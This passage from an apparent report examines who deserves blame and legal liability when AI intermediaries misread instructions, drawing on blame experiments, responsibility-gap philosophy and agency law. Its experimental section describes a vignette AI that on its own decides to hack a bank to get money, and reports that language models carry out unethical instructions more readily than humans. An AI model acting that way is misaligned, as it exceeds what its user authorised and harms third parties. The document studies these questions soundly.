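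The result is fairly reassuring for people who give vague guidance, since readers blamed Brown less than the AI for a method he had not asked for. But they still rated his blame at 50 out of 100 on average, which is a lot for three innocuous words. The clinic's manager gave much more detail than Brown did, and might expect to be blamed less.

### Adding the developer, and splitting the AI in two

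In another version of the story, readers learned that the AI's developer had skipped security tests that could have predicted the failure. They rated the developer at 82 for both causality and blame, although the developer was further from the theft than anyone else. Compared with the earlier version, Brown's ratings fell from 51 to 38 for causality and from 50 to 36 for blame. The AI's ratings did not change reliably.

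This happened even though the new version gave readers an extra reason to blame Brown. He had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously. Introducing a negligent company therefore appears to reduce blame on the user without changing how much people blame the machine.

This comparison is uncertain because only the earlier version mentioned that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, which may have made him seem worse. Carro and Lagnado had also tested the story without the campaign or the developer on a separate group of 50 people, who gave Brown 42 for causality and 45 for blame. Compared with those ratings, adding the developer lowered his causality by only 4 points and his blame by 9, and chance could easily produce differences of that size in groups this small. His rating for foreseeability fell by 13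 points, from 38 to 25, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

Another version is especially relevant to AI intermediaries because it divides the AI into a part that interprets and a part that acts. A language model reads Brown's request, plans the steps and directs a separate tool to hack the bank. The tool obtains the passwords and transfers the money. When Brown had asked only for money, readers' average blame ratings were 79 for the tool, 70 for the language model and 28 for Brown. Brown's 28 is far below the 45 in the story without the campaign, so this drop does not depend on that detail.

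The language model did the misreading, but the tool that acted on it received slightly more blame. The same pattern at the clinic would shift anger from the intermediary that wrote the rule to the records system that correctly applied it. But the story describes the tool as retrieving the passwords "autonomously", so readers may have thought it had some choice, unlike an enforcement point that only compares requests with rules.

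The result also suggests that describing the technology in more detail can make the user look less important. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over more components when they see more components. A company that calls its product a simple assistant might therefore leave its customers with more of the blame than a company that explains how its product works.

### Why studies disagree about humans and machines

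Reviews of earlier research differ on whether people blame machines more than humans. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, concludes from the literature that people generally blame AI agents more for similar behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. The reviews also differ on the results of a study by Stuart and Kneer. Carro and Lagnado report that a robot received less blame than a human or a corporation for the same decision, while Nguyen and colleagues describe the blame as relatively similar for all three.

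Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. One is whether people blame the AI more than the human who worked with it. Another is whether they blame an AI more than they would blame a human who did the same thing. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no. When the AI chose to hack the bank, it got more blame than Brown did, 74 against 50. When Brown made the same choice on the AI's vague suggestion, he got 94, compared with the AI's 74.

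The results also depend on how participants were asked to assign blame. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, and in the story with the developer the three average blame ratings add up to 187. Nguyen and colleagues' participants had to divide 100%, so assigning more fault to the AI meant assigning less to someone else. They had also just learned a legal definition of fault based on whether a party exercised reasonable care, which fits a machine awkwardly. These differences probably help explain why they assigned the AI no fault in three-quarters of their judgements, while Carro and Lagnado's participants gave it an average rating of more than 70 when it chose the method.

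A questionnaire that lists the AI as a candidate for blame may also suggest the idea to people. Banks interviewed 28 non-experts, and only about a third mentioned any bad behaviour when she began with open questions about language models. When she asked what they thought of the technology overall, half mentioned some, but they attributed more of it to developers, users or circumstances than to the AI itself. Specific examples of an AI behaving badly prompted many more complaints. Experiments on blame nearly always begin with a specific example, so they may overstate how often people would think to blame the AI unprompted.

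How much people blame a party may also differ from how much they think it should pay. Nguyen and colleagues describe a survey by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

### The overseer with one option

The studies above measure whom outsiders blame. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) instead asked the people in charge how responsible they felt. Their 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone, which ran into difficulty on every flight, for example in bad weather. After a warning sound, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or greyed out the unsafe ones until four, two or one remained.

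For the first nine flights, the right action was always among those available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would have at least one failure to think about. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's.

People with one option felt much less responsible than people who had a choice. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, and no groups with a choice differed significantly. Ratings of the developer did not change. The study's abstract reports no change for the AI either, although its results show a difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

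The restriction improved decisions only in the one-option group. This was the only version that made the drone safer, but it was also the one in which the human overseer felt least responsible, which is a problem for anyone who wants oversight to provide both safety and a sense of responsibility. Participants could still reject the last remaining action, but they rarely did. Across all groups, they rejected every available action in 50 of 2,800 decisions, according to the study's breakdown for each group.

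The clinic's administrator is in much the same position when an intermediary shows him one finished rule to approve or reject. The comparison is imperfect, because rejecting a rule sends it back for correction, whereas rejecting every action did nothing for the drone. Still, the results suggest he might feel more responsible if the screen offered two versions, one for assigned nurses only and one that also included nurses on cover. Faas and colleagues warn against offering choices merely to create that feeling. If both versions were missing the condition about which patients a nurse looks after, the administrator would feel responsible for a decision that could not have prevented failure A.

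Others may also disagree with a person's own sense of how responsible he is. The administrator may feel that he only clicked a button, while the board sees his name beside the approval. Faas and colleagues did not ask outsiders to judge the overseers in their study, so we can't learn from it how much the two views differ.

### Delegation changes what people ask for

So far, the person giving guidance has wanted something legitimate. But some people leave guidance vague so they can benefit from misconduct they would not commit themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who could profit by cheating and gave the task to a machine or another person.

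Participants in the experiments reported the results of die rolls, either themselves or through a machine. The version published in *Nature*, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that about 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules, and about 50% when they chose its training data. Honesty was lowest, at between 12% and 16%, when they only had to set the machine a broad goal, according to Neuroscience News. An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that the effect also held when delegation was compulsory.

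The researchers had predicted this order because goals and training data let people ask for dishonesty without spelling it out, which makes it easier to deny that they meant it. This complicates readers' sympathy for Henry Brown. A request to "generate money quickly" may come from someone who has never considered how the AI will do it, or from someone who would rather not know. A record of the guidance can't distinguish them because the words are the same.

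People who wrote their instructions in ordinary language did not always ask a machine to cheat more than they asked a human. Köbis and colleagues found a larger difference in compliance. Language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions, and explicit task-specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Because AI intermediaries refuse less often, they provide less of the protection that a human agent's refusal gives the people affected and, to some extent, the principal.

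Economists had already found that acting through another person can reduce punishment. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let one player divide money fairly or unfairly, or hand the decision to a second player. The players who lost out could then pay to punish either of them. When the second player chose the unfair split, most of the punishment went to that player rather than the delegator. Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011) found that onlookers also punished people less for taking money from someone poorer if they used an intermediary.

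These players lost real money, which makes their choices stronger evidence than ratings on a scale. The results don't fully apply to AI, because an AI, unlike a human delegate, can't be punished. If people shift blame to an AI in the same way, some of the punishment may disappear. That could not happen in Nguyen and colleagues' study, where jurors had to assign all the fault to somebody.

### Misread instructions remain mostly untested

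Most of this evidence comes from short written stories and from people who take online surveys for pay. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, and their jurors never heard a witness or argued with one another. The drone in Faas and colleagues' study could not hurt anyone. People who have actually lost records or a job may judge differently from people who only read about such a loss.

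The stories also give readers facts that would be uncertain after a real failure. Readers know that the AI chose to hack the bank and that Brown did not ask it to. In the Kiro case, outsiders still don't know whether the engineer approved the deletion.

None of the experiments varied how reasonable the AI's interpretation was. Robbing a bank is an unreasonable reading of a request for money, so Carro and Lagnado's story is closer to the clinic's failure A, in which the rule plainly departs from the guidance. The data-loss case is less extreme, but it doesn't compare a reasonable misreading with an unreasonable one. So we don't know whether people would blame the AI less for reading "looking after" as "formally assigned", or blame the manager more for not being clearer.

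The stories also have no character who reads and approves a proposed rule before it takes effect, so they don't measure how much people would blame an administrator who approved a faulty one.

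## Philosophical arguments: who deserves blame for a misread instruction

Carro and Lagnado's readers blamed the AI more than its user when it decided for itself to rob a bank, but their judgement does not settle whether it deserved the blame. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that a language model cannot be accountable, however capable it becomes. In his view, accountability requires a place in a practice where others can challenge what you say, penalise you and stop relying on your word. He argues that only people hold such a place, even though models also produce sentences. He leaves open whether future institutions could give one to AI systems.

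Schmitz and Bryson (2025) point out in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that penalties keep officials in line because people care about their rank and time. Some philosophers hold that a sufficiently complex system could in principle be a moral agent. Even if they are right, the clinic has no practical way to hold its intermediary accountable, so it still has to work out which people, if any, deserve blame for a misreading.

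### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody deserves it comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so its makers and operators cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case.
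3. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for what it does in such cases.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody at the company could have predicted the delay. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so even a better programmer could not have removed them all.

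The second premise only partly fits the clinic. A language model in a product like the clinic's usually does not keep learning from each customer, but the same worry arises because nobody can reliably predict how it will interpret a given sentence. However, the model's output is a written rule, and Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct a system that stores its knowledge as explicit symbols. In failure A, where every nurse can read every record, the provider could not have known that the model would drop "they are looking after" from this particular sentence. But the clinic had the rule before it took effect, and one test would have exposed the fault.

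Failure B, in which the system locks out a nurse covering a shift, is a better case for a responsibility gap. The clinic had just as much control over that rule, but "assigned nurse" looks right to anyone who is not thinking about cover shifts. People failed to foresee the problem, and machine learning had little to do with that. A human programmer who knew nothing about hospital rotas could have chosen the same field. The argument for a gap is strongest when the model judges each request directly against the written guidance, because then nobody has a rule to inspect.

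### Delegating is also a choice

Critics of the argument look further back, to the decision to use the machine at all:

1. People who knowingly expose others to a risk deserve blame for the resulting harm if they had a duty to keep the risk reasonable and failed to do so.
2. Providers and deployers choose to sell, configure and use AI intermediaries, and they know or should know that these misread some guidance.
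3. Therefore, they can deserve blame for a misreading that nobody could have predicted in detail.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that a trained military commander can deserve blame for knowingly sending an unpredictable system on a mission where it unlawfully kills civilians. So can a car company manager who allows a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more hesitant to blame the technology's developers, who have less power over management decisions.

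Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls that a different point. He adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He believes society cannot do without learning machines for work such as planetary exploration and medical diagnosis. The clinic could do without one, because somebody could write its two access rules by hand.

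He also rejects an appeal to statistics, arguing that knowing how often lifts perform well does not rule out errors. That is true, but people can decide whether to take a risk without a guarantee. A provider that knows its model sometimes drops conditions knows enough to warn its customers and build a check.

Schmitz and Bryson go further, arguing that "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost, result from decisions about the technology and the institution, so AI does not make them inevitable. They are writing about government offices, but the same applies to the clinic. If nobody there answers for the access rules, someone set it up that way or failed to arrange otherwise.

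This reply justifies blaming people who were careless, but those who took care may still be blameless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it reduces both the overall risk and the risk to each person, and if its makers keep failures as rare as the technology allows. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem.

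Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object to letting engineers set the standard of care. An engineer might consider one dropped condition in a thousand sentences an excellent result, but patients might disagree if that omission opened their files to every nurse.

### What people are owed when nobody is to blame

Blame is only one of the things that can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, each of which could appear at the clinic:

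- **Culpability:** everyone who contributed to a wrong has a legitimate excuse. This could be true of failure B.
- **Moral accountability:** people can no longer explain their actions to one another. The administrator might be unable to tell the nurse why the system refused her.
- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. If the clinic is public, a software company may have settled what "looking after" means without any public scrutiny.
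- **Active responsibility:** people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The manager might assume that the IT office tests every rule, while the IT office assumes that the manager has checked the meaning.

These gaps can occur separately. After failure B, the clinic could show the patient which database field caused the refusal, even if nobody was culpable. After failure A, several people may be to blame, but if the provider saved none of the intermediate steps, perhaps nobody can explain where the condition was lost. A culpability gap is much easier to accept when the patient still gets an explanation and someone corrects the rule.

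Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that technology or compensation alone can close all four responsibility gaps. Making a model explainable is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing them, since people may understand a failure only afterwards. A perfect explanation of how the model chose "formally assigned" would not have reminded anyone about cover shifts. No-fault compensation could help the patient, but it would not require anyone to learn why the dose was missed.

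The philosopher John Danaher has warned that people who cannot find a proper target for blame may look for a scapegoat.

### The moral crumple zone

The scapegoat is often whoever was nearest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied high-profile accidents in automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Her argument, set out in steps, is roughly this:

1. Blame is fair only in proportion to a person's control over what went wrong.
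2. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may have had little control over the system's behaviour.
3. Therefore, people who hold the operator responsible for the whole failure are blaming the wrong party.

A moral crumple zone protects a technological system at the expense of its nearest operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An Observer column on the blog Memex gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet, and the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian.

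The 2009 Air France crash is a hard case because the pilots were flying by hand when the aircraft went down in the Atlantic. The autopilot had disconnected, and they did not recover from the stall that followed. They had more control over the aircraft than the clinic's administrator has over a language model. How much blame they deserve depends partly on whether their training and instruments had prepared them to take over so suddenly.

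Boeing's 737 MAX 8 is a clearer case. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed safety work on a new subsystem and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence. But the MAX 8 version had important differences that nobody explained to the pilots, and two fatal crashes followed. The pilots cannot fairly be blamed for mishandling something they had never heard about.

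An operator has no such defence if he had enough information to recognise the fault, and the time, authority and means to stop it. In failure A, an administrator who saw only code and a notice that it had compiled is in a moral crumple zone. If the screen had instead shown the manager's sentence next to a plain-English version of the rule, "Nurses can view patient records," and he had approved it without reading either, he would be negligent. That an AI wrote the rule would not excuse him.

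Elish's sympathetic label could shield operators who are negligent. But it applies to people with limited control, who can still deserve blame for how they use the control they have. The administrator can deserve blame for approving a rule unread, while the clinic deserves more for sending him 200 rules on a Friday afternoon, since it could have foreseen that he would skim them. The same reasoning applies to the engineer in the Kiro dispute.

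Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that operators generally act in good faith and use their best judgement with the information they have. This is sensible for anyone redesigning a system, because punishing one administrator leaves the next one using the same system. But it doesn't help decide what a particular administrator deserves, because it already assumes that they acted in good faith and used their best judgement.

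### For whom does the intermediary decide?

In failure A, everyone can agree that the rule is wrong. Failure B is harder because the intermediary had to choose between defensible readings, and the better choice may depend on whom it is choosing for. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent may be deciding for a "low-level agent", such as its user, or a "high-level agent", such as a designer or regulator, who can control many decisions at once.

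In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second accident saves more people on average (1.5 rather than 1), but many people would still choose to save one person for certain, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral.

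Now suppose a designer has to set one policy in advance for 100 such choices with independent outcomes. The cautious policy saves 100 people, while the risky policy saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the cautious policy seems unreasonable at this scale, so the designer should program the system to maximise the expected number of lives saved, although an individual coordinator could reasonably refuse the gamble.

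This makes it difficult to share responsibility between the user and the designer:

1. Anyone who will be held responsible for a decision has some claim to have it made from their point of view.
2. When outcomes are uncertain, the user's point of view and the designer's can call for different decisions.
3. Therefore, the system cannot always satisfy both claims, and holding both parties responsible may be unfair to one of them.

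An intermediary has to choose between readings whenever guidance is ambiguous. Suppose that reading "looking after" narrowly is certain to cause each clinic one unit of harm a year through delayed care. A broader reading avoids the delays but carries a 1% chance of a privacy breach that does 60 units of harm. The broader reading has a lower expected harm, 0.6 units, but a cautious manager might still accept the delays to rule out a breach.

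A provider with 1,000 such clinics would compare 1,000 units of harm under the narrow reading with an average of 600 under the broad one. If breaches happen independently, the broad reading does more harm only if there are at least 17, which has a probability of about 3%. The provider therefore has a strong reason to choose the broad reading for everyone. If one clinic then has a breach, its manager can fairly object to taking the blame for a gamble she would have refused.

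The provider's case depends on breaches being independent. Thoma assumes independence in her examples, but it is doubtful when one model writes the rules for every clinic. If a single attack could exploit the same broad rule everywhere, the provider would face a 1% chance of 60,000 units of harm. It would then be taking the manager's gamble on a much larger scale, without many separate outcomes to average out the risk.

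Letting each clinic choose its own reading of the guidance would respect reasonable disagreement. It would also give the manager real control, and therefore most of the responsibility. But Thoma warns that designers who allow cautious settings may produce worse results overall. She also notes that a designer can try to follow users' values without giving them any control. Most of the responsibility should then arguably stay with the designer. The same applies when an intermediary silently guesses what the manager meant.

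### When a principal answers for a proxy

In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) argues that blame for a human proxy's action depends on the limits of the proxy's authority. When an action is authorised, the principal and the proxy both intentionally take part in it, so they share the blame if it is wrongful, unless one of them has an excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault. For example, an owner and an estate agent both deserve blame if they sell a house with a defect that both knew or should have known about.

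The duty to compensate depends on whether the proxy stayed within its authority, which also matters in agency law. If a spokesperson makes the announcement her company authorised, the company must compensate outsiders for any damage. If she carelessly ignores its instructions, the announcement counts as hers and she owes the company compensation, although the company may also be liable for supervising her badly.

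Garcia-Godinez holds that a proxy must be an autonomous agent that accepts the role, which rules out instruments. The AI intermediary would be an instrument, at least on Fenoglio's view. The provider could still be a proxy if the clinic hired it to write the rules rather than just buying a tool from it. Garcia-Godinez treats a subcontracted IT company as a proxy in his own example, where the company installs an AI system that breaks data protection rules.

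On this account, the rule in failure A falls outside the provider's authority, because the manager never authorised access for every nurse. The provider would owe the clinic compensation, and the clinic might also have to answer for poor supervision. In failure B, the rule fits the wording of the guidance, so the clinic appears to be the rule's author and owes the patient compensation.

But Garcia-Godinez also considers a company that authorises a spokesperson to announce a new policy without specifying the wording. If the spokesperson uses derogatory language, the company made the announcement but may not be the author of those words. The clinic could argue that it authorised a rule about nurses and their patients but not the phrase "formally assigned". That might weaken the case for blaming the manager, but it would not free the clinic of all responsibility, because in his view an organisation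 can be responsible for an action it owns but did not author.

### Tracking and tracing

Most of these arguments begin after something has gone wrong. Santoni de Sio, working with Jeroen van den Hoven, developed a standard that organisations can apply beforehand, called meaningful human control. It rests on the idea that people have morally relevant control over a system when it fits their reasons and abilities, even if they do not directly cause each thing it does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two conditions:

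- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its people and procedures, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** for each relevant action, at least one person involved in the design, development or use of the system understands what it can and cannot do. That person also knows that others may rightly hold them responsible, and is able to live up to that role.

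An intermediary can meet the tracking condition and fail the tracing condition. Suppose the clinic uses a model that checks each request against the shift rota. It admits nurses on cover and refuses those who are just curious, so it tracks the manager's reasons. But the manager thinks the IT office is in charge of the model, the IT office thinks the provider is, and the provider has never seen the clinic's rota. The tracing condition fails because nobody who understands the model's weaknesses expects to answer for them.

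A system can also satisfy tracing but fail tracking. In failure B, the administrator might understand that the rule checks only formal assignments and will refuse everyone else, and accept that he must answer for it. The clinic would then satisfy tracing, but its system would still ignore a good reason to admit the nurse on cover. An emergency override could restore tracking without any change to the AI, because people in the system can respond to reasons that the software misses.

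In Failure A, the rule fails the tracking test because it ignores the manager's stated condition. It probably fails the tracing test too if the administrator saw only a notice that the code had compiled.

Both conditions leave difficult judgements open. Tracking requires someone to decide whose reasons are relevant, which brings back Thoma's problem when the manager and the provider want different risks. Tracing identifies someone who can answer for the system, but that person may not deserve all the blame. If the clinic gives the administrator a short course and a new title, it could formally satisfy tracing while creating a moral crumple zone. To fulfil the role, he needs the time and authority to reject a rule.

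### Is choosing to delegate enough for blame?

Matthias would say that deploying a system is not enough to make someone blameworthy, because blame requires control over the particular action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it can be enough if the person knows the system is unpredictable and has a duty to prevent harm. For Garcia-Godinez, a principal who authorises a wrongful action shares the blame unless there is an excuse.

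Consider two clinics that let a model judge each request, so neither has a rule to inspect. One tests the model on hundreds of sample requests, including ordinary cover shifts, and fixes the problems it finds, while the other does no testing. At each clinic, the model later refuses a nurse's request and a patient misses a dose. The nurse at the careful clinic was on an unusual kind of cover that nobody had thought to test, whereas the nurse at the careless one was on an ordinary cover shift.

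The three views can agree that the careful clinic is not to blame. Matthias would find a responsibility gap, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci could accept that gap as unavoidable, and Garcia-Godinez could excuse the clinic's ignorance. They disagree about the careless clinic. By Matthias's argument, the careless clinic would also be blameless, because nobody there could have predicted that particular refusal either. This is hard to accept, since an afternoon of testing would probably have revealed the problem. A clinic deserves blame if it delegates without making a reasonable effort to learn how the system fails, but not for delegating alone.

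Imagine a third clinic that also tested nothing but whose model, by luck, never refuses anyone it should admit. If carelessness is what deserves blame, the awkward result is that this clinic deserves as much as the unlucky one, although no patient will ever have a reason to complain about it. Thoma discusses a similar worry, raised by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, about owners of self-driving cars. Some of the cars will meet a dangerous situation and cause harm, although their owners behaved no differently from the rest. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would hold all users of such cars collectively responsible, and Thoma notes that holding the companies responsible would also avoid the unfairness of blaming only the unlucky owners.

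## Legal sources: who is liable for a misread instruction

Courts decided cases about misread instructions long before software could interpret them. Most of these cases belong to agency law, which governs people who act for others (agents), such as brokers, lawyers and employees. Its starting rule is that a principal, the person the agent acts for, usually has to accept the agent's reasonable reading of an unclear instruction, even if the principal meant something else.

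### When an agent may guess

The leading English case is *Ireland v Livingston* (House of Lords, 1872). Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to agents in Mauritius for 500 tons of sugar at a maximum price. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons within his price limit, and they sent that. Livingston refused the cargo because he had wanted the whole order in one ship. The Lords decided that his letter could also be read to allow more than one shipment. Because the agents had adopted that reading in good faith, he had to take the sugar.

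A principal can weaken their position by staying silent. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a document could reasonably be read as authorizing agents to make provisional contracts that would bind their principals unless the principals objected. If the other side had relied on that reading and heard nothing within a reasonable time, a jury could treat the silence as assent. That reasoning would count against a clinic manager who heard that nurses on cover could not open records and did not change the rule.

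American lawyers usually start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow although it is not a statute. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), a teaching text, reproduces its test for whether an agent's reading is reasonable:

1. If the agent knows what the principal means by the words, that meaning governs.
2. If not, the agent must read them as a reasonable person in the same position would. That person would consider the context, any facts the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal.

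An agent also has authority to take steps that are necessary or incidental to the task. In Open Casebook's example, someone who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console.

Later English judges narrowed the agent's freedom to guess. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the Court of Appeal said that an agent facing an obvious ambiguity may have to ask before acting, especially if time permits and modern communications make it easy. Livingston's agents would have waited weeks for a reply from Liverpool. An AI intermediary can send the manager a question immediately, so guessing is much harder to justify.

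The duty to ask does not cover clear but unwise instructions. In 2018, fraudsters tricked Fiona Philipp into telling Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her before each payment, and she confirmed both. She later argued that Barclays should have refused because it had reason to suspect fraud. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court rejected this argument because a bank must promptly carry out a clear instruction that its customer has authorised. A bank must still make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to think that a customer's agent is defrauding the customer, because the customer may not have authorised the payment.

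The ruling concerns bank accounts, but the distinction is also useful in the clinic example. If the manager had typed "All nurses can see all records", an intermediary that gave every nurse access to every record would have followed her instructions, however bad the policy, and she would have little basis for claiming later that it had misread her.

### A human clerk at the clinic

If the manager had given her sentence to a human clerk, the result for failure A under agency law would be much the same as under Garcia-Godinez's account of proxies. The clerk would have had no authority to make the rule, and could owe the clinic compensation for going outside the manager's instructions.

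For failure B, the answer depends on what the clerk knew when reading "looking after" as "formally assigned".

| What the clerk knew | Was the reading reasonable? |
|---|---|
| Only the sentence, and that the software has a field for assigned nurses | Probably |
| That the manager uses "looking after" to include cover | No, because her known meaning governs |
| That the shift rota lists nurses on cover | Probably not, because a reasonable clerk would have considered it |
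| That the phrase could mean either, with the manager at the next desk | Probably not, because the clerk should have asked |

This test resembles the distinction between a permitted reading and a mistranslation, but it depends more on what the agent knew. A rule can fit the manager's written words and still lack authority if she explained last month that she meant something else.

Authority mainly settles the dispute between the clinic and its clerk, but a patient's claim follows different rules. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) that an employee commits while doing assigned work. Writing access rules is assigned work even when the clerk does it badly, so the clinic could owe a patient compensation for failure A even though nobody authorised the rule. In failure B, a clerk who read the sentence reasonably may not have been negligent.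 The patient who missed a dose would then need to show some other negligence, such as the clinic's failure to provide an emergency override.

### Whether software can be an agent

An AI intermediary does not have the legal status of a human clerk. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent consents to act. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that current law treats an AI system as property, with no duties of its own. The clinic therefore cannot sue its intermediary for exceeding its authority.

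In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that agency law is nevertheless a good framework for deciding how such systems should behave. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment, without specifying which website to use, what to sell or how to market it. Kolt says that no principal can foresee every such question, and that agency law has developed over centuries to address what a human agent should do about them. The agent must infer what the principal wants and sometimes ask. He suggests training AI agents to remain uncertain about their users' goals, which should make them ask more often.

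An agent's duty of loyalty can rule out a reading that the wording of an instruction allows. Kolt cites the rule that an agent must not exploit gaps in an instruction for its own benefit or a third party's without the principal's consent. Suppose a clinic tells its intermediary to share appointment data with "our partners", and the intermediary counts its own provider as a partner. The words may allow that, but a human agent who resolved the ambiguity in favour of an outside company would need more than the wording to justify the choice.

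Kolt accepts that the usual ways of controlling human agents may work poorly for AI systems. For example, an agent must tell the principal relevant facts it knows, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a language model "knows". Monitoring is also difficult when a system makes many decisions quickly and nobody can interpret them.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (2026) that the comparison fails at an earlier stage. Agency law assumes a principal who instructs an agent, but several parties shape how an AI agent behaves. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions and tools, and the user types a request. The user cannot see or change most of this and often has no contract with the companies responsible. If the clinic's intermediary drops a condition, the cause could be the model's training, the developer's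 hidden instructions or the host's length limit.

Cheong and colleagues also doubt that a court could say what a careful AI agent would have done. Licensing exams, malpractice cases and professional codes have built up a standard for human professionals over decades. Benchmark scores rank models, but a judge can't tell from them whether a competent intermediary would have read "looking after" as "formally assigned". The court could instead ask what a competent human administrator would have done with the same information. A bad reading would then not count as reasonable just because most language models share it.

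Their objection is strong against treating the software as the agent, but weaker against treating the provider as one. Agency law allows an agent to have several principals, and to appoint a subagent and answer to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A company that the clinic hires to write its access rules is an ordinary agent that uses a language model. If the clinic only bought a tool, its claim would depend mostly on the contract and on product liability law.

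### Claims against the clinic and the provider

Under American law, a principal can owe damages for its own carelessness or for its agent's. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies this distinction to people and companies that delegate work to AI. A principal is itself careless if it chooses an agent without reasonable checks ("negligent selection") or fails to watch over the agent's work ("negligent supervision"). It may also have to pay for the agent's carelessness ("vicarious liability") if it has enough control over how the agent works. Hiring an independent contractor does not usually create vicarious liability.

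The first two theories fit the clinic reasonably well, since neither requires a court to treat software as an employee. The clinic may have been negligent in choosing the intermediary if it never asked how often it drops conditions, and negligent in supervising it if nobody tested the rule. Gabison and Xian argue that riskier tasks require more supervision, so an AI agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more than one that books a holiday. The risk of handling medical records is closer to that of the library project.

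Vicarious liability is harder to apply. Cheong and colleagues argue that its usual test does not suit software, because courts ask whether an employee's conduct was part of the job or served a personal purpose. In American cases, drunkenness on duty can fall within a sailor's job but not a truck driver's. Software has no personal purposes. But that could make the test too easy to satisfy rather than impossible to apply, since almost everything the intermediary does is in some sense its assigned work.

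A claim against the provider may depend on whether the intermediary is a product or a service. For a defective product, American courts usually apply strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The defect can lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. For a service, the victim must show that the provider failed to take reasonable care. Gabison and Xian report that software has features of both and that courts decide case by case which it is.

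After failure A, a provider with an excellent testing programme would therefore have a good defence if it sold a service, but a weaker one if it sold a product. The difference narrows in some courts, which judge a product's design by whether a safer alternative existed. An obvious alternative would be to add a simple check that compares the conditions in the guidance with those in the finished rule.

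Gabison and Xian also consider who can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. That test favours holding providers liable, since users can rarely inspect a model and usually cannot repair it. Providers can reply that they don't know how each customer will use the system. Both arguments apply to failure B.

A contract can divide such risks in advance, but a patient who never signed it keeps their claim. If a court cannot separate how much each of several companies contributed to a loss, it may hold each liable for the whole amount. Suppose a patient loses $50,000, and the clinic, the provider and the model's trainer all helped cause the loss. The patient could collect the full amount from the clinic, which would then have to pursue the other two for their shares. If the provider had gone bankrupt, the clinic could have to bear the provider's share too.

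### A system's conduct as evidence

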